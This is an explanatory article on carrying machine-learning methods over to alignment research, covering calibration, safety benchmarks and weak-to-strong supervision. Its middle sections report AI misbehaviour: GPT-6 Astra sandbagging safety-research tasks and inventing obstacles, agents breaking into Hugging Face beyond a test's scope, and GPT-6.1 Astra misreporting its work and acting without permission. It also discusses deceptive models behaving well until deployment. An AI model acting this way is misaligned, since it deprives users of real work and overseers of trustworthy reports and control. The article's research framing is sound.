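# Which Machine Learning Methods Carry Over to AI Alignment, and How Machine Learning Researchers Can Start Work There

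## What alignment researchers are trying to do

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including where the systems' work is hard to check. News reports use a shorter definition. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, for example, describes alignment as how well a system fits human intentions and values. For machine learning researchers, the difficulty of checking matters most, because most standard machine learning tools assume that the right answers are available.

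Alignment work divides roughly into training models and checking them. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, build methods, environments and datasets for training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest. They also test whether the models stay honest and harmless across a wide range of circumstances.

Alignment and capability are separate properties, though they can be hard to separate in practice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, released on 3 September 2026, reports that the model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, given the right tools and with no person guiding each step. A high score on this capability doesn't show whether the model would use it against a company its user never mentioned, which is a question about alignment.

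Misuse differs from misalignment in that the user has the bad intention, as when a fraudster asks for a phishing letter and the model obediently writes it. A misaligned model behaves badly even when the request is legitimate. OpenAI treats both as routes to the same harm and says it strengthened its protections against both. The two overlap in jailbreaks, which are prompts that people craft to make a model drop its restrictions. The user has a bad intention, but the model also fails to behave as its developer intended, so alignment researchers study jailbreaks too.

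### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means showing the network an example, computing a loss (a number for how wrong its output was) and adjusting every weight slightly to lower the loss. Developers usually train a model in three stages, and at each stage the behaviour it learns can differ from what they wanted.

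In pretraining, the network learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* lists the company's sources as public internet data, data from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The loss is $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. This loss favours likely text, which is often false. For example, halfway down a web page about a popular myth, the best prediction for the next sentence repeats the myth.

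The next step is supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write examples of good responses to requests, and the developer continues training the model on those examples with much the same loss. The resulting model behaves like an assistant, but it copies the faults of the demonstrations as well as their strengths. A subtler problem is that many different rules fit the same examples. A model that has learned to be accurate and a model that has learned to sound like the people who wrote the demonstrations may look identical on the training set, but they give different answers to a question that the writers would have got wrong.

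The last stage is reinforcement learning from judgements. The model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, a judge gives it a score $r(x, y)$, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The judge can be a person, a second model trained to imitate people's preferences, or an automatic check such as a set of software tests. With human judges, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, OpenAI's reasoning models also learn through reinforcement learning to write a long internal chain of thought, try several approaches and catch their own mistakes.

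The gap between what developers intend and what they train a model to do is easiest to see here, because the score is an explicit proxy for the intention. If judges tend to prefer confident answers, training makes the model's answers more confident. In the extreme case, called reward hacking, a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts these failures into three kinds, and the scheme is still useful for diagnosis. In the first, the designer wrote down the wrong objective, so the system would do harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. In the second, the designer has the right objective, or can at least consult a person about each case, but frequent checks are impractical, and the system extrapolates badly from the few cases checked. In the third, the objective is right, but the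 training data is poor or the model is too limited to learn from it. More data helps with the third kind but does not fix a wrong objective.

### Weights, activations and access

A trained model is a file of weights. When it processes a sentence, each layer computes a vector for every token, often several thousand numbers long, and passes these vectors to the next layer. The vectors are called the model's activations. Unlike the weights, they change with each input, so they are the natural place to look for what the model has computed about a particular sentence, such as whether the sentence is false.

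Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model, usually on a far smaller dataset than the original one. It doesn't have to change every weight. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common shortcut, the researcher freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it. The model then uses $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner dimension is 16, the researcher trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This brings fine-tuning within a single researcher's budget.

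How much of this an outsider can do depends on their access to the model. Researchers who have the weights can read the activations, compute gradients, fine-tune freely and alter the network's internals to see what changes. Those with access only to an API (an interface for sending requests to a model on the developer's machines) can send text and read the reply. Some APIs also return token probabilities or offer fine-tuning as a service, but the weights stay with the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement offers that model through ChatGPT, an API and Amazon's cloud, so an outside researcher can question Astra, attack it with hostile prompts and grade its answers, but cannot look at its activations. Outside work on model internals therefore mostly uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Whether a result found there holds for a larger closed model is a separate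 and often difficult question.

### The problems that recur

The first problem is how to supervise work that people cannot check. A patient can tell whether a surgeon was polite, but usually not whether the operation was the right one. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announcement gives an AI example, in which a superhuman model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code and no person can reliably say whether it is safe to run. RLHF depends on people's judgements, so where those judgements fail, training rewards whatever looks good to the judge. A milder form of the problem appears well before models become superhuman. Amodei and colleagues imagined an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray phones, and that cannot ask people about every object on the floor.

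It is also hard to tell whether a model is honest, because people who give a model a long task mostly rely on its own report of the work. OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, when given safety-research tasks, reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. They then built matched coding tasks that differed only in framing. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes the results: Astra met about 10% of the items on a hidden grading checklist when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like work on capabilities. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that this was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treats such tasks as dubious and avoids refusing openly. Either way, the user gets worse work without being told. Reading the chain of thought may not reveal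 the problem, since in most of these sessions it contained no plain decision to underperform. OpenAI had already found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information there.

Good behaviour also has to stay stable on inputs that are unfamiliar or hostile. Strategies that suit the robot in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor, and Amodei and colleagues worried most about silent errors, where the system gives no sign that it is in a situation it can't handle. Hostile inputs come from someone searching for a weakness, like a caller whose convincing story persuades a bank clerk to drop a procedure the clerk follows all year. Progress on these problems does not automatically survive the next round of training. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. With the next version it released, GPT-6.2 Astra,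 the company saw jailbreak resistance slip and had to adjust which requests the model refuses, according to the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Alignment researchers also try to specify goals that still lead to the intended behavior when a system optimizes for them. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they close will get short calls. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its path if that saves a second. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over vases, but the robot could still damage the many other things in the room.

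One way to discourage side effects is to penalize an agent for changing its environment. Amodei and colleagues considered several such penalties, each of which sounds reasonable until one asks what a strong optimizer would do with it. Their difficulties give a fair impression of what research on the problem is like. The simplest penalty is the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the world and the initial one, but an agent that minimizes it will also resist changes it didn't cause, including other people's actions. A better penalty compares the future under the agent's plan with the future in which the agent does nothing. But doing nothing can be drastic, as when a robot carrying a heavy box stops, and the result depends on how one measures distance, since a spinning fan may count as a constant environment or as one that never stops changing. Another option is to penalize the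 agent's empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of influence that is roughly how many distinguishable futures its actions can select between. By this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit, because it selects between two futures.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The best recent evidence that these problems remain open comes from OpenAI, which is well placed to solve them. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of its internal agents, which were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. With that incident in mind, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, and OpenAI called it its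 most aligned model.

Less than four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release it in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The new model was better at finishing hard tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two ways it was worse than its predecessor in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

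Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding what the company calls laziness, meaning that a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) also reported that OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence against unauthorized behaviour. This trade-off helps explain the scope problem, because an access restriction is also an obstacle, and a model that has learned to get past obstacles needs some other reason to respect it. It is less clear why the model also became less honest. Training that rewards finished tasks may also reward reports that make tasks sound finished, but this is a guess.

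Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after pausing training of its most capable systems until it had cut off the models' internet access. In the system card passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI rates the new model about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. So one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 seems to have persisted to some degree in a model that OpenAI was willing to release. The 0% score from early September was presumably accurate for that model on that test, but it did not predict the effects of further training.

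### The invitation to machine learning researchers

The case for treating alignment as ordinary machine learning work goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016, when much of the public debate concerned superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley thought that researchers could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them tended to produce imprecise speculation. They described the problems in terms of supervised learning and reinforcement learning, proposed experiments for each problem, and predicted that the problems would matter more as systems became more autonomous.

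In December 2023 OpenAI made a similar appeal and, together with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students could apply for one-year fellowships of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research. OpenAI required no experience in alignment and said it was actively looking for people who had not worked on it before. The application page for *Superalignment Fast Grants* called controlling AI systems much smarter than people "a solvable machine learning problem", which was more a statement of confidence than a finding. Applications closed on 18 February 2024.

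## How to tell whether a machine learning method will transfer

A method that works on its original benchmark can fail on an alignment problem, usually because it depends on something that the benchmark supplied and the new problem lacks. Five questions catch most of these failures before anyone spends money on an experiment:

1. Are correct labels available?
2. Does the test data resemble the data the model will meet in use?
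3. Is a good average result enough, or does a single failure matter?
4. Could the model react to being measured?
5. Does the gain exceed what a more capable model would bring by itself?

A bad answer shows which part of a method needs replacing, but doesn't rule the method out. Classifier calibration is a good test case because it is simple and most machine learning researchers have used it.

### Calibration as a worked example

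A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it gets 70% of the cases right where it is 70% confident. Neural networks are often overconfident, and the usual repair is temperature scaling. The network computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Normally $T = 1$. To calibrate the network, the researcher keeps the weights fixed and picks the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on held-out labelled examples. With two classes and scores of 3 and 0, the network's confidence is 95% at $T = 1$ and 82% at $T = 2$. The top class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

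Temperature scaling needs correct labels to fit the temperature. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions about long pieces of code and are right 80% of the time, while the model is right 95% of the time and is 95% confident. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 77% of the questions. Temperature scaling then lowers the model's confidence towards 77%, which makes a calibrated model underconfident. If the model has instead learned to copy the labellers' mistakes, it almost always agrees with them, and temperature scaling makes it nearly certain of answers that are wrong 20% of the time. The held-out loss can't reveal either error, because the held-out labels come from the same people.

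The fitted $T$ is also specific to the data it was fitted on. As with fine-tuning examples, many different rules fit the same data, and *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns that these rules can diverge on inputs outside that data. In alignment, some shift in inputs is almost guaranteed, because developers test a model on tasks they can check and people then use it on tasks the developers can't check. Further training can also undo calibration. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in the base models they were made from.

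Calibration is a property of averages, so a perfectly calibrated model that is 99.9% sure of each of a million actions will still get about a thousand of them wrong. That error rate is acceptable for film recommendations but not for drug doses. The standard is much higher when every action must be safe. Andrew Critch calculated in a 2020 survey of research areas that to be just 55% sure that a million operations will all be safe, one needs each to be about 99.99994% safe. More ambitious methods have the same problem. UK AISI points out that some oversight protocols aim to make a model honest in all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, which leaves open how much harm the model could do in the rest. An attacker may also be able to find those cases on purpose.

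An image classifier's confidence depends only on the image, but the confidence a language model states in words can change with anything in the prompt, including signs that the prompt is a test (evaluation awareness). In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put 30 models in situations that rewarded a false answer, such as writing a press statement, then asked about the same facts several times in a neutral way to establish what each model believed. They avoided prompts with names like "John Doe" or "ABC Company", since a model might take them for a test. Grok 2 contradicted its own belief in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 27%. Calibration measured on neutral questions therefore doesn't show how a model will report its confidence when the situation rewards overstating it.

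Whether calibration gains go beyond capability gains depends on the metric. Let $C$ be the model's confidence and $a(C)$ its accuracy at that confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 if the model was right, 0 if not), and it splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(a(C)-C)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[a(C)(1-a(C))\big]$$

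Only the first part measures calibration, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second part shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second about 0.05 (lower is better). When Ren and colleagues compared chat models, low Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while low RMS calibration error had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score is acceptable for comparing calibration techniques on one fixed model, but a company that reported it across model generations could present ordinary gains in accuracy as an improvement in safety.

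Calibration therefore transfers to tasks that people can check, if researchers use the right metric and collect fresh labelled data after each round of training. It doesn't yet transfer to the tasks that make alignment hard. In a 2022 review of safety research areas, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors thought plenty of people were working on ordinary calibration. They saw more room for work on calibration against adversaries and on new outputs such as conditional probabilities of events.

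### What rises with capability anyway

The calibration result comes from a larger test of whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from capability. Ren and colleagues used the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including exams, mathematics problems and common-sense questions. They rescaled each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1 and found the first principal component, the direction along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variance, and each model's position along it was its capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and the team called any correlation below 0.40 low.

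| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions in ways people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Recognizing moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Hard science questions, for oversight research | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Older adversarial text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Social bias in hiring-style decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
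| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoiding harmful choices in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking dangerous biological knowledge | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied mostly tracked capability. Scores on tests of knowledge rose with capability, while scores on several tests of what a model tends to do stayed flat or got worse. They offered this distinction between knowledge and tendencies only tentatively, and warned against relying on it without measuring.

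The result is less damaging for some areas than it looks. Oversight researchers use GPQA to test whether a weak judge with some form of help reaches the right answer, which a model's own GPQA score doesn't measure. A correlation across many companies' models also can't show what a given technique does to a given model. The result also depends on one number summarizing capability reasonably well, which researchers still dispute. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis by Kearns in which a single factor explained 72% of the shared variance, and another by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors across 60 models.

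The models in the 2024 study are now old, but later measurements mostly support the conclusion that greater capability does not by itself make models behave safely. In the MASK experiments, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training compute across 27 models (a correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency towards unsafe actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark that covers much newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on harm avoidance. Its subject is narrow, so it provides little evidence about other risks such as sabotage.

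The most careful of the later studies, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), found mixed results. It compared up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using two knowledge exams to measure capability. More capable models did better on customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). With 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, but the estimates were too uncertain to show a real change. An early result from seven models had suggested a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, so a correlation of that size from only seven models is weak evidence of a real relationship.

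Wang and colleagues also found that models from different developers differed in safety even when their exam scores were similar. This is consistent with the idea that training choices matter as well as scale, but the comparison can't prove it. A benchmark can also have a low correlation with capability and still be a poor measure of danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that benchmark designers often assume, without justification, that their tasks are linked to real harm.

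### Whether safety work may also raise capability

Some researchers go further and want safety work to avoid raising capability at all. Hendrycks and co-authors assessed how much general progress would help with each problem and how much work on the problem would speed up general progress. They wanted the second effect, which they called capabilities externalities, to be minimal. They therefore preferred research on honesty to research on truthfulness, because truthfulness includes plain accuracy, which the whole field already works on. They also avoided training on people's preferences between outputs, since people prefer smarter models.

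Ren and colleagues add that if a safety property improves whenever models improve, companies will deliver it anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that scale won't fix. They also worry that a lab can train a bigger model, report a better TruthfulQA score and call it safety progress, and that a researcher can make the same claim in a grant application.

The reply is that a useful safety method may well raise capability, and avoiding all such methods would exclude some of the most needed ones. Someone has to work out how to supervise systems whose work people can't judge, even if the same technique makes those systems better at mathematics. Developers are also more likely to adopt a method that improves their product. RLHF spread partly because it made models both better behaved and more useful. Hendrycks and co-authors recognize that work in their own preferred areas can have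 the opposite effect: a model that avoids gaining power may be worth less to its owner, and adversarial training sharply reduces image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images.

A high correlation between safety and capability also doesn't prove that the safety work was redundant. If someone invents a good safety technique and every developer applies it to its newest models, those models will be both the safest and the most capable. The same correlation would appear if safety improved without any dedicated work. Ren and colleagues accept a version of this. They would count it as a success if a widely adopted technique made robustness rise with scale, and would then have researchers move to other problems.

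A researcher can avoid part of the dispute by measuring the excess. Suppose that, across models without the new method, each extra point of capability comes with $\beta$ extra points of safety. If the method raises capability by $\Delta C$ and safety by $\Delta S$, its excess is

$$\Delta S - \beta\,\Delta C$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a method that adds 4 points of capability and 10 of safety has an excess of 8, so most of its safety benefit would not have arrived with a better model. This addresses the redundancy argument but not the worry about acceleration, because the added capability may also help someone build a weapon. How much that matters depends on how dangerous one thinks faster progress is, and on whether other companies would have made the same advance a few months later.

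### How others have ranked the subfields

Disagreement about side effects is one reason published rankings of alignment research conflict. The rankings also use different scales and define the areas differently, so the rows below match only roughly. Critch scored areas out of ten and stressed that the scores were entirely subjective. Hendrycks and co-authors gave each area one to three dots.

| Area | Critch (2020): helpfulness, neglect | Hendrycks and co-authors (2022): importance, neglectedness, tractability |
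|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | 1, 3 (robustness to them) | 3, 2, 2 (detecting them) |
| Interpretability | 8, 6 | 3, 1, 1 |
| Several interacting agents | 2, 4 (multi-agent reinforcement learning) | 3, 3, 1 (cooperation) |
| Learning people's preferences | 1, 1 | Not rated |
| Honesty | Not scored | 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration | Not scored | 2, 1, 2 |

Critch scored research areas on how much they help "existential safety", meaning preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. He gave robustness to unfamiliar inputs 1/10. Companies can't sell products that break whenever conditions change, so he expected them to do this work with or without safety researchers. He also thought the field paid too little attention to the people, institutions and other AI systems a system would operate among.

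Critch gave interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, 8/10 largely because he thought technical research helps most when it makes a future rule feasible. If regulators ask companies to explain their models' decisions and nobody knows how, companies can dismiss the demand as impossible. That becomes harder once researchers have published a workable method. Accountability (8/10) and computational social choice (7/10) scored well for the same reason.

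Hendrycks and co-authors agreed that interpretability is important, but gave it the lowest rating for both neglectedness and tractability. The field already had funding and a large community. They thought it had repeatedly missed its own goals, such as finding a function that someone else had planted in a network, and it also lacked metrics. Critch's argument requires only enough progress to make a rule look reasonable, whereas theirs requires that one more researcher working for a year produce a measurable result.

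The disagreement over unfamiliar inputs comes from different forecasts about companies. Critch assumed that commercial pressure would be enough to solve the problem. Hendrycks and co-authors pointed to Tesla, which had collected petabytes of driving data without solving robustness. Later evidence favours their view, at least for hostile inputs. Companies had strong reasons to stop jailbreaks, yet Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models resisted them no better than weaker ones. Hendrycks and co-authors also wanted to use detectors of unusual inputs to watch AI systems for signs of misbehaviour.

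*The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, published in 2025 by UK AISI's research fund, lists eleven disciplines: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, economic theory and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning, cognitive science, interpretability, benchmark design and evaluation, methods for post-training and elicitation, and AI control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it tries). The order runs roughly from theory to experiment and is not a ranking. The Alignment Project says it chose areas it considers underrated, and that some have longer descriptions mainly because its own staff and collaborators have worked on them.

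The agenda still conflicts with the empirical view of what counts as progress. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* calls for proofs of what a model can hide in its outputs, and its *Computational Complexity Theory* is about when a weak supervisor can safely oversee a stronger system. Ren and colleagues regard oversight research, as currently measured, as mostly capability research under another name. The disagreement comes from different standards of evidence. UK AISI wants worst-case assurance, which no benchmark average can provide, while Hendrycks and co-authors chose problems that researchers can experiment on now. UK AISI's alignment team sees a drawback in this preference. It warns that researchers drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or empirically tractable and neglect others that matter more overall.

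The reasons behind these rankings are more useful for choosing a method than the numbers are. Neglect scores in particular go out of date quickly. In 2022, Hendrycks and co-authors described honesty as a new area with only early research. Three years later, the MASK team tested 30 models for honesty.

### Whether present methods will carry over to much more capable systems

All these measurements come from existing models. Sceptics, including some in the field, argue that they reveal little about systems far more capable than people. UK AISI calls today's methods for training and controlling AI "likely insufficient" for future systems.

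The argument is that a more capable system does more work that people can't judge, so their labels become less reliable just as mistakes become more serious. Such a system will also face situations that no test resembled, and its skills may carry over to them while its good behaviour doesn't. A model with the wrong goal and a good understanding of its training could also behave exactly like an aligned model until deployment. Both would produce a long record of good results, so researchers couldn't tell them apart by running more tests of the same kind. Hendrycks and co-authors list several criticisms, including that adaptive, self-aware models could get around current honesty techniques and that the hidden behaviours researchers plant for practice may look nothing like real ones.

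Empirical researchers answer that such arguments have been poor predictors of how neural networks behave. Ren and colleagues give the example of adversarial robustness. One could plausibly argue that scale will solve the problem because a very intelligent system wouldn't fall for trivial tricks, or that it won't because attackers will improve as fast as defenders. In image classification, performance on naturally confusing photographs correlated with ordinary accuracy at 0.98, while resistance to deliberately computed distortions correlated with it at −0.42. Neither argument had predicted that split. Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to machine learning safety research, although they accept that speculation can help identify possible failures. Researchers can then build small versions of those failures, for example by training a strong model on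 a weaker model's labels.

This answer is persuasive about how to choose problems today, but less so as reassurance about much stronger systems, because trends can reverse. In early tests on TruthfulQA, larger models did worse because they had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text, but still larger models then did better. A trend that looks good now could reverse too. The argument about deceptive models is even harder to test because, if it is right, results will look good until the failure.

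A researcher can at least check for the more ordinary kind of failure by running a method on models of several sizes. If the gain shrinks as the models grow, the method probably won't transfer to the systems that matter most.

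## Training a strong model with weak supervision

Weak supervision means training a model on labels that are noisy, partial or from an unreliable source. Machine learning researchers have long used it because correct labels are expensive. In alignment, correct labels may be unavailable, and the model may be better at the task than everyone who labels its training data.

### Combining unreliable labellers

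The classic method estimates how reliable each labeller is from how often the labellers agree. Dawid and Skene published it in 1979, with doctors' assessments of patients as their example. Suppose three doctors answer the same yes-or-no questions, make mistakes independently and are equally accurate on both answers. Nobody knows which answers are right. Let $a_i$ be doctor $i$'s accuracy, and let $c_{ij}$ be the rate at which doctors $i$ and $j$ agree minus the rate at which they disagree. Then

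$$c_{ij} = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Three doctors form three pairs, which give three equations in three unknowns. If the first and second doctors agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then $c_{12} = 0.48$, $c_{13} = 0.32$ and $c_{23} = 0.24$. So $(2a_1 - 1)^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, and if the doctors do better than chance, the first is right 90% of the time. The second is right 80% of the time and the third 70%. The best vote weights each doctor by $\log\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}$, so the weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, and the two weaker doctors together narrowly outvote the best one.

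Data programming, which Ratner and co-authors introduced in 2016, replaces the doctors with short programs. Someone building a spam filter might write a rule that flags any message asking for a bank password, then a few dozen more of similar quality. A statistical model estimates each rule's accuracy and combines the rules' votes into a probability for each message. An ordinary classifier trained on those probabilities can then judge messages that no rule covers.

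*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) notes that these methods infer quality from agreement by assuming that labellers make their mistakes independently. Three doctors who learned from the same outdated textbook will give the same wrong diagnosis, and the method will rate all three more highly. Hard tasks make shared mistakes more likely. If a program is too long for any reviewer to follow, they may all miss the same bug, and no way of weighting their votes will find it.

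Labels also play a different role when the student (the model in training) is more capable than every labeller. A spam classifier learns from its labels what spam is. If a large pretrained model can already tell safe code from dangerous code, it needs the labels only to learn which of its abilities to use. The labels' accuracy is then a poor guide to their value. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the labellers have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better in the case where it cannot represent the labellers' largest errors, and so cannot learn them.

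### The weak-to-strong experiment

Nobody can yet test how well people supervise a model far more capable than themselves across the board. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a substitute in which a small model supervises a large one. The researcher picks a task with known answers, splits the training data into halves and proceeds as follows:

1. Fine-tune a small model on the first half, with correct labels. This model is the teacher.
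2. Let the teacher label the second half.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the teacher's labels. This model is the student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling.
5. Compare all three on test data with correct labels.

If the student does better than its teacher, the result is called weak-to-strong generalization. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

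$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0.

PGR can mislead when it is reported without the three accuracies it is calculated from. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions with two different teachers. The student reached 77.9% accuracy with GPT-2 as its teacher and 88.1% with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, so it made about half as many mistakes with the better teacher. PGR was nearly the same (0.46 and 0.45) because the better teacher also left a smaller gap to close. A small gap also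 makes PGR noisy, and with the better teacher, one percentage point of accuracy changed PGR by about 0.10.

Every such experiment should also compare the student with the large model given a good prompt and no fine-tuning. In some of the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, students of very weak teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, even though they may have beaten their teachers.

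The correct labels in steps 4 and 5 are only for measuring the result. Nobody has them in the situation the experiment imitates, so a method that uses them to decide when to stop training, or which of ten runs to keep, does not solve the problem. Burns and colleagues, however, checked their methods against correct answers many times during development. To limit the effect on their results, they kept their largest model and about half of the language datasets out of those checks.

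### What OpenAI found in 2023

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. These models are now well out of date, but the pattern of results across tasks still matters. The models had to answer yes-or-no questions made from 22 language datasets, find the best move in chess puzzles, and predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

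| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning on the teacher's labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 across the largest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 across small gaps | Bootstrapping: each model teaches a slightly larger one |
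| ChatGPT preferences | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations: a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 |

The weakest results came from predicting people's preferences. This was the task closest to real alignment work, because developers train the reward model for RLHF to make these predictions. As students grew, PGR rose on the language datasets but fell on chess, so an experiment on one task at one size would have misled researchers about the other task.

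The confidence loss deserves a closer look because most later work compares itself with it. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards the teacher's label even where the student has good reason to disagree. Burns and colleagues added a term that pulls the student towards its own current answer:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability of "yes", $f_w(x)$ is the teacher's, and CE is cross-entropy. The term $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's answer, which is 1 if $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to its maximum over the first fifth of training, so the student first learns from the teacher's predictions alone, and its own answers then gain weight. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

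This is the same as training on a mixture of the two answers. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the training target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, which lowers the student's probability only slightly. The target would be 0.3 under plain fine-tuning.

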